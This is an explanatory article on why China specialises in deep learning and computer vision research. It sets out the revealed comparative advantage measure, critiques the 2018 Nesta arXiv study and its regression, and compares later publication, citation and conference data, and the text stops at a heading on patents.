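# Why China specialises in deep learning and computer vision research: the data and policy explanations

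## What it means for a country to specialise in a research subject

A country specialises in a research subject when that subject makes up a larger share of its research than of the world's. By this definition, China specialises in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence, and in computer vision, the branch of computer science that gets information out of images and video. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) measured this specialisation in *Deep learning, deep change?*, a paper for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. The paper suggested China's large datasets and targeted policies as causes, but tested neither.

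### Deep learning and images

In machine learning, an algorithm finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a human expert. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, which learn their own features from data. Each layer is a large set of simple numerical units that transforms the output of the layer before it. During training, the network makes a prediction for each example, and an algorithm compares it with the right answer and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, later layers represent more abstract features than earlier ones. In a network trained on photographs, early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to wheels or eyes.

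Labelled data are examples paired with the right answer, such as a photograph tagged "bicycle" or a recording with its transcript. People usually supply these answers. Unstructured data, such as photographs, video, speech and text, have no fixed table format. Each column in a table of loan applications has its own meaning, but a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 120,000 numbers, none of which means much alone. A small movement of the camera changes nearly all of them.

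Vision researchers used to design the useful measurements themselves, which is called feature engineering. Nesta's *Is AI eating software?*, an earlier analysis by the same three researchers, describes that work as slow and costly, and credits deep learning with removing the need for it. The idea of neural networks goes back to the 1950s, and Klinger and colleagues attribute its late success to large labelled datasets from the web and powerful graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel.

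In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton combined these ingredients in a deep network that classified photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. Their paper became the landmark for the method. Vision suited it well because the web was full of photographs, and a person can name the main object in one at a glance, which makes labels fairly cheap. The method succeeded in speech recognition before vision, and in language and robotics afterwards, according to Andrew Ng, an AI researcher quoted by Nesta.

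Deep learning then spread very unevenly across computer science. In Nesta's count, the ten computer science categories that adopted it most accounted for a third of all papers but 94.5% of deep learning papers. Vision, sound and language, which all involve unstructured data, were prominent among them.

### arXiv and its subject labels

Those papers came from arXiv, an open website where researchers post their work, often before a journal or conference has accepted it. Volunteer moderators check that submissions are relevant and meet basic scholarly standards, but they do not review them as a journal would. The site's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 computer science articles, plus 15,395 filed mainly under another field and cross-listed to computer science.

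Authors choose subject labels for their papers, and moderators can change them. arXiv's *Category Taxonomy* defines each label. Computer vision, image processing, pattern recognition and scene understanding come under cs.CV, work on human language under cs.CL, and all aspects of machine learning and its applications under cs.LG. The label cs.AI can mislead anyone counting papers, because its definition excludes vision, robotics, machine learning and language. Nesta found that cs.AI was not among the fields where deep learning had been heavily adopted.

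Deep learning papers have no label of their own, so researchers have to identify them by the words they contain, and studies differ on which papers count. Klinger and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern classed computer vision outside deep learning, while in their own data computer vision was one of deep learning's main areas of application.

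A paper can carry several subject labels. A paper on training a network to steer a robot by camera, for example, could reasonably be labelled robotics, vision and machine learning. In the 2018 data, deep learning papers averaged about 2.8 subjects and other papers about 2.9. Klinger and colleagues counted each paper under every subject it was labelled with, so the subject totals add up to far more than the number of papers.

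### Relative comparative advantage

The usual measure of specialisation is relative comparative advantage, or RCA:

RCA = (country's papers in the subject ÷ all the country's papers) ÷ (world's papers in the subject ÷ all the world's papers)

A country is specialised in a subject when its revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in that subject is above 1. For example, if a country publishes 1,000 papers, 200 of them on deep learning, and the world publishes 10,000, 1,250 of them on deep learning, then deep learning makes up 0.20 of the country's output and 0.125 of the world's. The country's RCA is 0.20 / 0.125 = 1.6. Dividing the country's share of the world's deep learning papers (16%) by its share of all papers (10%) gives the same result.

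The formula comes from the study of trade. *The F-measure for Research Priority* (Rousseau, 2018) traces it to Béla Balassa's 1965 index of export specialisation and, for scientific papers, to the "activity index" that J. D. Frame introduced in 1977. The trade term "advantage" is a little misleading here, because a country can have one without being better than any other country at anything.

It does not require the country to publish the most papers either. Add a larger country, B, and divide the remainder among twenty small countries of equal size:

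| | All papers | Deep learning papers | Deep learning share | RCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Country B | 4,000 | 400 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Twenty small countries together | 5,000 | 650 | 13% | 1.04 |
| World | 10,000 | 1,250 | 12.5% | 1 |

Country B publishes more deep learning papers than any other country, and twice as many as A, but its RCA is below 1. The United States was in a similar but less extreme position in the 2018 data. It produced about a third of the deep learning papers and about a third of the other papers, so it was the largest producer but had an RCA near 1.

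The basic formula ignores quality, giving a trivial paper the same weight as a famous one. One remedy is to weight each paper by its citations relative to the norm for its subject, as *A new bibliometric approach to assess the scientific specialization of regions* (2018) does in a related index. Suppose country A's deep learning papers receive half the world's average citations for that subject, and its other papers receive exactly the average for theirs. Its 200 deep learning papers now weigh as much as 100, its total falls to 900, and its index drops from 1.6 to 0.89. Klinger and colleagues used a simpler method, calculating RCA only from papers with more citations than the median for their year. Both methods measure quality only roughly, because citations reflect attention.

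RCA measures capability, meaning what a country's engineers can build, even less directly, because it covers only what people chose to write up and post where the database would find it. A company can sell excellent face recognition without publishing anything about it, and a university department can publish steadily on methods that nobody uses.

### Limits of the arithmetic

The maximum possible RCA depends on the size of the subject and the size of the country. In the invented world, a country that published only deep learning papers would have an RCA of 1 / 0.125 = 8, and no country could score higher. The maximum falls as a subject's share of all papers grows. Deep learning went from 3% of the computer science papers in the 2018 data before 2012 to 15% afterwards, which lowers the maximum from about 33 to under 7. An RCA of 3 would have meant 9% of a country's papers in the first period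 and 45% in the second. A country's share of the world's papers also limits its RCA. A country with a third of them cannot exceed 3 in any subject, because at 3 it has published every paper in that subject.

A single paper can change a small country's specialisation score a lot. If a country publishes ten papers in all, having three on deep learning instead of two raises its score from 1.6 to 2.4. Klinger and colleagues therefore restricted their analysis to larger countries and regions.

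A high RCA in one subject also lowers a country's average RCA in the others. If every paper belongs to exactly one subject, a country's RCAs must average 1 when weighted by each subject's share of world output. Country A has 80% of its papers outside deep learning, against 87.5% for the world, so its average RCA in everything else is 0.80 / 0.875 = 0.91. If deep learning rose to 30% of its output and the world's share stayed the same, that average would fall to 0.80. A low Chinese RCA in programming languages, for example, might therefore result entirely from a high RCA in computer vision.

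Rousseau states that no country can score above 1 in every subject if the subjects do not overlap, but arXiv subjects do overlap because a paper can carry more than one label. In a hypothetical world of 10,000 papers with only two labels, 6,000 papers carry the vision label, 6,000 carry the learning label and 2,000 of these carry both. A country with 1,000 papers, 700 under each label and 400 under both, scores 1.17 in both subjects, only because its papers carry both labels more often than the world's papers do. Overlap also means that high scores in deep learning and vision partly reflect the same papers, since a paper on deep networks for images raises both scores.

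The ratio can also change even if a country publishes the same number of papers in the subject. In an example from Rousseau, one country publishes 200 papers in a field out of 12,000 in total, and a second publishes 1,400 out of 100,000. The first leads by 5.33 to 4.48. The second country then publishes 17,000 fewer papers in other fields and the same number in this one, which puts it ahead by 5.34 to 5.28. Similarly, if Chinese vision researchers post on arXiv and Chinese researchers in other subjects mostly publish elsewhere, China's RCA for vision goes up in arXiv data.

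Rousseau concludes that a country's own policy is never the only cause of a change in the index. He prefers a measure that leaves out world output in all subjects. It is the harmonic mean of the country's share of world output in the subject and the subject's share of the country's total output. Country A scores 0.18 on this measure and country B scores 0.15, much closer together than their 1.6 and 0.8 on the index, because B's volume now raises its score.

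*Reflections on the activity index and related indicators* (Rousseau and Yang, 2012) describes another defect: a country whose index is already above 1 can lower it by publishing more in the field. In the paper's example, a country has 190 of the world's 200 papers in a field and only ten papers outside it. When it publishes ten more in the field, its index falls from 1.9 to 1.86. A small addition can have this effect only if the country's share of the field's papers and the field's share of the country's papers add up to more than 1. Country A's two shares add up to 0.36, and ten more deep learning papers would raise its index from 1.6 to 1.65. The defect can safely be ignored for China.

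A country's specialisation score also depends on how papers are sorted into disciplines. *Impact of a reclassification of Web of Science articles on bibliometric indicators* (2024) compared two ways of sorting the same journal database. Countries' scores shifted because papers moved between disciplines at different rates in different countries. A result based on arXiv labels therefore needs checking against independently classified data.

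### The data explanation and the policy explanation

The data explanation is that China specialises in computer vision because it has more usable image and video data. Neural networks improve with more examples, so researchers with access to many images can do work that others cannot, and more of them take up the subject.

The policy explanation is that China specialises in computer vision because the state funded it, awarded contracts for it or set goals for it. Researchers follow grants, jobs and customers, and would do so even if their data were no better than anyone else's.

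The data explanation would be stronger if, among otherwise similar researchers or firms, those with access to more images moved further into vision research. It would also be stronger if Chinese researchers trained their models on Chinese image collections. If they mostly use the same benchmark datasets as everyone else (shared, public collections of labelled examples on which researchers train and compare methods), China's own stock of images can have little direct effect on what they publish. The images must also be usable, and police footage that researchers are not allowed to access is no use for training their models. If China has abundant data of all kinds, including speech and text, it should specialise in language research too.

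The strongest evidence for the policy explanation would be that vision research grew after a programme began, and grew faster in the subjects and places the programme funded than in similar ones it did not fund. A specialisation that existed before the programme needs another explanation, which could be an earlier policy. The number of vision papers should also rise, because revealed comparative advantage (RCA) is a ratio and can increase without any growth in that number.

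A police contract for face recognition brings a company revenue and may also bring it video, so either could explain the company's later growth. Separating the two effects requires comparing firms whose contracts were of similar value but came with different amounts of footage. If the firms that got more footage grow more, the data made a difference beyond the money.

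## The 2018 study that found China's specialisation

Klinger and colleagues wanted to know whether deep learning is a general purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can use, like electricity. They also asked whether deep learning research does best in regions with companies able to apply it. They included China in their statistical model only as a control, a variable that researchers add so that it does not distort the estimates they care about.

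### From papers to regions

Klinger and colleagues started with more than 1.3 million arXiv papers and kept the roughly 134,000 that carried a computer science label or the statistics label for machine learning. arXiv's own information on authors can be incomplete, so they looked up each title in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of 140 million academic documents, to get the authors' institutions, the publication date and the citation count. They found 90% of the papers there. The lookup also served as a quality filter, because they took a match to mean that the paper had appeared in a journal or conference proceedings.

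They then matched each institution's name to a register of research institutes with map coordinates. Where no name matched exactly, a program picked the most similar one. In the notes to its public dataset, Nesta says that the similarity scores range from 0.85 to 1, that those under 0.95 may be suspicious, and that a few perfect scores are also false matches. The final data held about 240,000 institution-paper pairs. A joint paper by a university in Beijing and one in California produces two pairs, one for each region.

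Some of the most active deep learning institutions on arXiv were companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu and Huawei. In the 2019 version of the paper, Klinger and colleagues say they left out papers by researchers at multinational companies because they could not tie them to a single place. The country scores therefore describe universities and institutes better than they describe whole national research systems. Leaving out Google and Microsoft probably lowered the American score for deep learning, and leaving out Baidu and Huawei may have lowered China's. The paper does not show which effect was larger.

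### How the study identified deep learning papers

Klinger and colleagues used a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. An earlier study had instead searched for a fixed list of terms. The topic model analysed 168,000 words and short phrases and found 28 topics. The researchers identified two of these as deep learning from phrases such as "neural network" and "convolutional neural networks" (a design widely used for images).

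Each word in a topic has a weight, and a paper's score on the topic is the sum of the weights of the topic's words that appear in its abstract. A paper counted as deep learning if its score on either topic reached half the weight of that topic's heaviest word. For example, if the heaviest word weighs 0.6, the threshold is 0.3, so an abstract passes with one word weighing 0.35 or two words weighing 0.2 each.

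One prominent phrase can therefore be enough for a paper to count as deep learning, so the label is rather broad for older papers. A 2008 paper on controlling a motor with a small neural network might well count, although its network had few layers. Klinger and colleagues also tried a stricter version that required both topics, which left only 1,604 papers. They looked at random samples from the two sets, found them about equally relevant and kept the larger set, but did not report an error rate.

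The text gives the size of that larger set as 15,062 papers, but the descriptive table gives 15,602, probably because someone swapped two digits. Either number is between 11% and 12% of the total, and the discrepancy doesn't affect the findings about China.

### China's score before and after 2012

China's share of the world's deep learning papers was more than double its share of the other papers. A share exactly twice as large gives an RCA of about 1.8 rather than 2, because RCA divides by the country's share of all papers, including those on deep learning.

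That comparison pools all years, which inflates the score of any country whose output grew late. Deep learning made up 3% of papers before 2012 and 15% afterwards, so a country that published only in the later period, at that period's average, would have 15% against a pooled world figure of about 12%. It would score 1.26 without being specialised. Late growth could therefore account for part of China's lead. Deep learning's share also rose within the later period, to almost 20% in 2017 by Nesta's count, which adds a little to the effect, but late growth still cannot easily account for the whole lead.

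Calculating scores separately for each period removes most of this problem. Klinger and colleagues found that, for papers published after 2012 with above-median citations, China had the highest RCA of the large countries, with Hong Kong and Singapore next. The top band on their map runs from 1.35 to 1.73, which puts China at about 1.7.

China's score before 2012 was much the same. Klinger and colleagues took this as a sign that China had built up advanced AI capabilities before the deep learning boom. If they were right, any policy that explains the specialisation would also have to date from before the boom.

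The early score rests on few papers, though. The two percentages and the overall total imply that only about 1,000 deep learning papers were published worldwide before 2012, and the citation filter removed some of those. If 50 of the remaining papers were Chinese, random variation in that count would be about 28% in either direction, so a measured RCA of 1.7 would be compatible with anything from 1.2 to 2.2. It is reasonable to conclude that China was already specialised, but the evidence that its specialisation hardly changed is much weaker.

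The regional data are a further reason for caution. In the 2019 version, the correlation between being a Chinese region and being specialised in deep learning is 0.11 before 2012 and 0.34 afterwards, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Small paper counts in the early years would weaken the first correlation even if nothing had changed. The specialisation may also have spread from a few centres to more provinces. China's national score depends mostly on the regions that publish most, such as Beijing, while the correlation gives every region equal weight, so both measures could be right.

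This is consistent with China's rapid growth. In its earlier analysis of the same source, Nesta found that China more than doubled its share of highly cited papers in the subjects that used deep learning most. A country can produce much more research without becoming more specialised. If its share of the world's deep learning papers rises from 6% to 12% while its share of all papers rises from 3.5% to 7%, its RCA stays at 1.7.

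### The regression

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with several other quantities at once. Here the outcome was each region's RCA in deep learning after 2012, and the sample was the 451 regions in the top quarter by arXiv output. In slightly simplified notation, the full model was:

Later RCA = β0 + β1·E + β2·R + β3·F + β4·(R × F) + β5·(R × T) + β6·A + β7·China + ε

The regression estimates each β, and ε is what the model leaves unexplained. The estimates for the full model barely changed between the first two versions of the paper. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate.

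| Term | What it measures | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Region's RCA in deep learning before 2012 | 0.126 (0.043) | 0.124 (0.060) |
| R | Specialisation in research related to deep learning | 0.006 (0.084) | −0.010 (0.078) |
| F | Specialisation in industries related to deep learning | −0.135 (0.090) | −0.154 (0.072) |
| R × F | Related research and related industry together | 0.229 (0.111) | 0.245 (0.094) |
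| R × T | Related research together with all technology companies | 0.207 (0.080) | 0.205 (0.068) |
| A | Region's total arXiv output | −0.083 (0.081) | −0.078 (0.080) |
| China | 1 for a Chinese region, 0 for any other | 1.586 (0.212) | 1.584 (0.223) |

To calculate R, Klinger and colleagues measured how often each arXiv subject appears on the same papers as deep learning, and gave more weight to a region's specialisation in the subjects that appear with it more often. To calculate F, they used Crunchbase, a commercial directory with entries for 257,000 organisations. They trained a program to predict a company's sector from its description, then ran the program on the abstracts of research papers. It most often assigned deep learning papers to data analytics, artificial intelligence and software, so companies in those sectors count most towards F.

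The study's main argument rests on the two product terms. A positive coefficient on R × F means that related research is associated with more deep learning specialisation where related industry is also strong. On its own, R had a coefficient of about 0.16, which fell to roughly zero when R × F was added to the model. Klinger and colleagues read this as evidence that research and industry help each other.

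The R × T term may be mislabelled. It correlates at 0.84 with total arXiv output but only −0.05 with related research, which would make more sense if the code had multiplied the number of companies by total output. The China coefficient rose only from 1.549 to 1.586 when the term was added, so it does not depend on whether the label is right.

Most variables are measured in standard deviations, which describe how far a quantity typically varies from its average. Specialisation persisted only weakly, since a region one standard deviation above average in early specialisation was about 0.13 standard deviations above average later, other things being equal.

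The China variable differs because it takes only the values 0 and 1. The paper describes all variables as standardised, but this one cannot have been, because its correlation of 0.34 would then have given a coefficient of about 0.33. The reported coefficient is 1.54 to 1.59, depending on the terms in the model, so it must be the gap in RCA, measured in standard deviations, between a Chinese region and an otherwise similar region elsewhere. The paper does not give the standard deviation of regional RCAs, but if it were 0.5, the gap would be about 0.8 points of RCA. The correlation and coefficient also imply that the sample included only about twenty Chinese regions.

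R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, was between 0.15 and 0.17. It fell slightly in both versions when F was added. Plain R-squared cannot fall when a variable is added, so these must be adjusted figures, which penalise extra variables.

The China variable accounts for most of that modest fit. Squaring its correlation of 0.34 gives an R-squared of about 0.12, and all the other terms together add between 0.03 and 0.05. Because the controls explain so little, the phrase "after controls" is weaker than it sounds. More than four-fifths of the variation between regions remains unexplained.

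The control for nearby industry may also work badly for China. Klinger and colleagues noticed that Chinese provinces were less visible in Crunchbase than in arXiv. If Crunchbase lists fewer of the companies in Shenzhen than of those in Boston, the model underestimates the industry around Chinese researchers. The China coefficient then includes any research that the missing companies encouraged.

Regions also count equally, though they are defined at different scales. The map data split London into boroughs, so Camden and Beijing each count as one region. The coefficient therefore describes the typical Chinese province in the sample, and a province with modest output affects it as much as Beijing does.

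### Deep learning and ten other subjects

Klinger and colleagues next ran the same model on ten arXiv subjects, which they called "quasi-controls", recalculating the related research and industries for each. The ten were vision, human language, two labels for machine learning, artificial intelligence, information theory, data structures, computer networks, social networks and logic. If Chinese regions had just started using arXiv more, for example, the China coefficient should have been high for all ten.

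In the 2018 study, deep learning and computer vision were the main subjects with a strong positive China coefficient. The paper explains this in half a sentence, saying that China has endowments that help these subjects, "such as large unstructured datasets and targeted policies".

The model had no variables for datasets or policies, such as the number of images or cameras, research budgets or the dates when programmes began. A few paragraphs earlier, Klinger and colleagues had listed skills, infrastructure and regulation alongside data and policy as factors their model might be missing. They gave no reason for later singling out data and policy. The regression would have produced the same coefficients if the true cause had been how Chinese universities train engineers.

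The comparison narrows the possible explanations a little. Causes that would raise Chinese output in every computer science subject, such as general growth in university funding, cannot explain a gap confined to two of them. If China's researchers favoured deep learning as a method, the two machine learning labels should have stood out too, and human language should have stood out if the cause were abundant data of every kind.

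The results for deep learning and vision are not independent, however, because many papers belong to both subjects, as Klinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In an invented example, vision makes up 12% of the world's papers, and 40% of vision papers and 8% of all other papers use deep learning. Deep learning papers are then 11.8% of the world total. If a country has twice the usual share of vision papers but uses deep learning at the same rates as the rest of the world, both within vision and outside it, 15.7% of its papers use deep learning. Its RCA in deep learning is then 1.3, purely because it does more vision research.

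In this example, vision alone could produce China's score of 1.7 only if it made up about 39% of the country's papers. So the overlap might explain much, but not all, of the deep learning result. China's RCA for deep learning papers outside vision and its RCA for vision papers that do not use deep learning would help to show how much, but Klinger and colleagues calculated neither.

### One variable for one country

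A dummy is a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1. The coefficient on a dummy for China measures the average difference between Chinese regions and all others that the rest of the model doesn't explain. It includes the effects of everything particular to China, such as its schools, its language, its habits of posting papers and the gaps in Crunchbase's coverage of its companies. More data of the same kind would not separate these effects, because all of them are present in every Chinese region.

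Separating the data and policy explanations requires a factor that varies within China or between several countries, such as access to video or state funding. For later work, Klinger and colleagues wanted to use outside shocks, such as changes in regulation or industrial policy, to identify causes more precisely.

The dummy also makes the uncertainty hard to measure. Regions in the same country share a government and a university system, so their scores tend to move together, and twenty Chinese regions provide less information than twenty unrelated ones. To account for this, economists usually calculate standard errors "clustered" by country, which allow for any pattern of similarity within a country. According to the notes to the results in both the 2018 and 2019 versions, the standard errors are clustered this way.

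*Pitfalls when Estimating Treatment Effects Using Clustered Data* (MacKinnon and Webb, 2017) shows why that method fails when only one cluster has the characteristic under study. The formula adds up each cluster's residuals (the gaps between the actual values and the model's predictions) and squares the total. But the regression sets the China coefficient so that the predictions for Chinese regions are right on average. Their residuals therefore add up to zero, and China contributes almost nothing to the estimated uncertainty of its own coefficient, although it should contribute most of it.

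MacKinnon and Webb found that with very few such clusters, the formula can understate the variance by a factor of 25 or more, which makes the ratio of a coefficient to its standard error about five times too large. Adding more countries to the comparison group does not help. MacKinnon likewise concludes in a more recent review, *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (2026), that reliable results need enough clusters both with and without the characteristic.

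The printed standard errors do not look clustered. In the simplest 2018 model, the three standardised variables all have a standard error of 0.044. The ordinary formula for independent observations, √((1 − R²)/n), gives the same number with an R-squared of 0.147 and 451 regions. In 2019 the standard errors differ between variables, so Klinger and colleagues evidently changed the method. But the standard error on the China coefficient stayed at about 0.22, and clustering by country should have made it much smaller, for the reason MacKinnon and Webb describe. Klinger and colleagues probably allowed some regions to be more variable than others but still treated them as independent.

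If so, the fivefold exaggeration does not apply here, and the standard error depends on how similar the Chinese regions are to one another. If the unexplained parts of twenty regions' scores have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 0.21 to about 0.46, and the coefficient is still more than three times the standard error. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.69, and the coefficient is 2.3 times that. The gap between Chinese regions and the rest is probably real, but far less certain than the printed standard errors suggest.

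To test whether China stands out from the normal differences between countries, one could give every other country its own dummy in turn and count how many coefficients are as large as China's. This is a simple form of what MacKinnon and Webb call randomisation inference. The chart of national scores allows a crude version of the test. China ranks first among the twenty countries with the most deep learning papers, and a country picked in advance would rank first by chance one time in twenty. That is modest evidence that China stands out, and it no longer holds if Klinger and colleagues added the China dummy because they had already seen China at the top.

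### The authors' own caveats and the later versions

Klinger and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They warned that arXiv has low barriers to entry, that researchers in different countries may not post papers there equally readily, and that research papers are an imperfect guide to what companies develop. They also said they could not rule out other local causes, including skills, finance and supportive policy. In the abstract of the 2018 version, they wrote only that the Chinese advantage "perhaps" underscores the importance of data and policies.

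The September 2019 abstract still includes that sentence. Klinger and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Scientometrics* in 2021, with a new subtitle, *Mapping the evolution and geography of a general purpose technology*. Its abstract still reports China's rise in deep learning research but no longer mentions a Chinese advantage after controls, or data and policy as possible reasons for one. It now emphasises local networks of researchers and companies, which were always the study's main subject.

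The 2021 paper keeps the footnote about the overlap between deep learning and vision, now worded as a plain statement that the overlap helps to drive the result, so the change is not a retraction and the comparison of subjects evidently survived peer review. The data are the same 134,000 papers, with the same 15,062 marked as deep learning, even though arXiv had grown from 1.3 million papers to 1.7 million in the meantime. The agreement between the three versions is therefore a check on the calculations and doesn't show whether China's specialisation would appear in papers from other sources.

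## What other publication data show, up to 2026

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), publishes the most detailed recent counts that go beyond arXiv. The current edition of its Research Almanac covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and counts each article towards every country where at least one of its authors works.

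### Vision compared with the rest of AI

China has authors on 35% of the computer vision articles in the Almanac, and the United States on 11%. For AI research as a whole, ETO's figures are 25% for China and 14% for the United States. China's RCA for vision within AI is therefore 35 / 25 = 1.4 (between 1.35 and 1.45, allowing for rounding of the percentages). The American RCA is about 0.8.

Computer vision makes up 44% of China's 459,932 AI articles, compared with 24% of American AI articles and about 31% worldwide. Outside vision, China's share of the world's AI articles drops to about 20% and the American share rises to about 16%. China still produces the most, but by a much smaller margin.

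The table compares vision with three other AI subjects. ETO counts an article as highly cited if it is among the 10% most cited articles published in the same year. Each ratio divides China's share of the subject by its share of all AI articles of the same kind.

| Subject | China, all articles | US, all articles | China's ratio | China, highly cited | US, highly cited | China's ratio, highly cited |
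|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 35% | 11% | 1.40 | 44% | 20% | 1.33 |
| Large language models | 29% | 15% | 1.16 | 24% | 22% | 0.73 |
| Robotics | 26% | 15% | 1.04 | 34% | 25% | 1.03 |
| Natural language processing | 18% | 15% | 0.72 | 20% | 26% | 0.61 |
| All AI | 25% | 14% | 1 | 33% | 24% | 1 |

In ETO's data, robotics is almost exactly at China's average, and natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, is far below it. ETO also reports that the United States leads among highly cited articles on natural language processing. These findings count against the version of the data explanation in which China has abundant data of every kind.

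The specialisation does not seem to extend to every field that uses images. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives China 19% of articles on autonomy, which includes self-driving technology, and 15% of those on AI in medicine, for ratios of 0.76 and 0.6. Cars and hospital scanners produce many images, but much of the research in these two fields does not involve images.

India and South Korea also lean towards vision. In the same counts, vision makes up 39% of India's AI articles and 36% of South Korea's, compared with between 26% and 28% for each of Britain, Germany, Japan, Canada and France. India's ratio is about 1.25, not far below China's, and Chinese policy cannot explain it. But India doesn't share China's lean among highly cited AI articles, where vision makes up 32% of India's, the same as for the world, and 43% of China's.

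### Citations

Chinese vision articles average 25.2 citations each, and American ones 45.6. This gap exaggerates the difference in influence for two reasons. Chinese articles have had less time on average to collect citations, because China's yearly vision output doubled between 2019 and 2024 while America's grew by a quarter. Averages also depend heavily on a few famous papers.

The highly cited category avoids both problems because it compares articles only with others from the same year and counts all articles above the citation threshold equally. The totals imply that ETO sets this threshold separately for each subject, so a country with average influence would have 10% of its vision articles above it. China has 12.6% and the United States 18%. An American vision article is therefore more likely to be highly cited, but China publishes so many more articles that it has over twice as many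 highly cited ones.

Some of that influence is domestic. CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, which covers 2010 to 2019, found that highly cited Chinese AI publications received only 35% of their citations from outside China. Researchers everywhere tend to cite colleagues they know, and when Chinese researchers write a third of the articles in a subject, they also supply many of the citations. This could raise China's share of highly cited articles more in vision than in language, where Chinese researchers make up a smaller part of the field.

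### Papers at vision conferences

Conference acceptance is a measure that doesn't depend on citations, because reviewers decide before anyone can cite the published version. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the main annual meeting on computer vision, accepted 2,878 of 13,008 submissions in 2025.

The *CVPR 2025 Venue Overview* on Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference data, lists 8,192 entries for China, 2,966 for the United States and 636 for South Korea, which ranks third. These numbers far exceed the number of accepted papers, so they must count authors or their affiliations. The site's *CVPR 2024 Venue Overview* lists 7,145 entries for China and 3,271 for the United States. The ratio of Chinese to US entries rose from 2.2 in 2024 to 2.8 in 2025.

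Counts of authors favour countries whose papers have long author lists, which may or may not apply to China. The Chinese total also probably includes Hong Kong, which was listed separately in the arXiv study but isn't here. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology alone has 198 entries in 2025. With the city's other universities, Hong Kong should easily have passed Canada, the last country listed, which has 234.

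The organisers' announcement for the 2026 CVPR conference reports 16,092 submissions, 24% more than the year before, and 4,089 accepted papers, but does not break these figures down by country (CVPR, 2026).

Counts from a vision conference need to be compared with other subjects, and CSET's high-impact study allows part of that comparison for an earlier period. China's share of papers at 13 leading AI conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. CSET also grouped papers by research topic. China's highly cited and top-conference papers were concentrated in general computer vision and in uses of AI in surveillance and industry. The American ones were concentrated in new deep learning methods, such as the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), and in AI ethics and safety.

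### Deep learning and vision before 2020

For deep learning, the best evidence outside arXiv is older. In *Deep Learning in Science*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020) searched Web of Science, a database of journals and conference proceedings in every field. They chose their search terms using Word2Vec, an algorithm that represents words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. They took the cluster of terms around "deep learning", dropped those that were too general, and kept the 30 most frequent phrases. They found 260,459 publications from 1990 to 2018 with at least one of these phrases in the title, keywords or abstract.

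The United States published the most in the 1990s, about 5,000 documents. China took the lead in the 2000s with about 20,000, compared with 14,000 for the United States. Between 2010 and 2018, China doubled its output and widened the gap. The European Union would have ranked first in the 1990s and 2000s if it were a single country.

Most of these documents are about neural networks in general. A search for "deep learning" alone returns 15,085 of them, and adding "neural network" brings the total to 219,782. Many of the early papers must have used networks with only one or two layers. Bianchini and colleagues checked that the general pattern of diffusion also held for a narrower sample of papers with phrases such as "deep neural".

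These figures are numbers of papers, not measures of specialisation, but a second database helps to interpret them. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2019) counted papers matching 64 AI keywords in Scopus, Elsevier's database of abstracts. In that count, China's total AI output first matched America's between 2008 and 2009. So for most of the decade in which China published over 40% more neural network papers than the United States, it published fewer AI papers overall. The two databases differ in coverage, but a contrast that large is hard to explain without specialisation.

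Ish and colleagues also measured the specialisation directly. Both countries turned to neural networks around 1990, and China did so much more strongly. To measure how widely each country spread its research, they used entropy:

S = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of a country's papers under each keyword. A country with every paper under one keyword scores 0, and one that spreads its papers evenly over all 64 keywords scores about 4.16. China's entropy fell sharply in the 1990s as neural networks came to dominate its research, while America's fell only slightly. Chinese interest in neural networks later declined, but more slowly than American interest. Even in 2018, neural networks made up a larger share of China's AI papers than any topic did of America's.

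These results make the arXiv finding about the years before 2012 more credible, because they rest on far more papers. China's preference for neural networks apparently dates from the 1990s, long before deep learning became popular. The results are weaker evidence about computer vision, because neural networks have many other uses.

Elsevier's 2018 report on AI research, which covers more than 600,000 publications from 1998 to 2017, goes back furthest on computer vision. According to TechNode's *China's AI research has grown its global impact but lags US, Europe* (2019), vision overtook neural networks as the most popular AI topic among Chinese academics in 2011, when they wrote about 3,000 papers on it. In 2017 they wrote about 6,500, more than twice as many as on neural networks, the next most popular topic. European researchers wrote about 750 more papers on planning and decision-making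 than on vision that year.

TechNode's figures show that vision was already China's largest AI topic in 2011, the year before the landmark ImageNet paper. They don't include world totals for each topic, so they can't be used to calculate RCA.

*AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, a 2020 CSET brief by Murdick, Dunham and Melot, found a similar order of events. It identified the papers in each subject with a machine learning model trained on the judgments of AI experts. By CSET's count, China passed the United States in vision papers in 2017, in AI papers overall in 2018 and in robotics papers in 2019. The United States still led in language processing when the brief came out. This order is to be expected, because a country that is growing in every subject will overtake its rival first where it is most specialised.

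Two other counts are consistent with China's specialisation in vision. CSET found Chinese affiliations on more than a third of English-language vision papers from 2015 to 2019, close to the current 35%. An analysis of Microsoft Academic Graph by the Chinese outlet Sixth Tone, reported by Taipei Times (2021), found that machine learning, language processing and robotics each made up a smaller share of China's papers than of papers from the United States, Britain, Germany or India. The low share for machine learning fits the arXiv regression, where the general machine learning labels did not stand out either.

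### Patents

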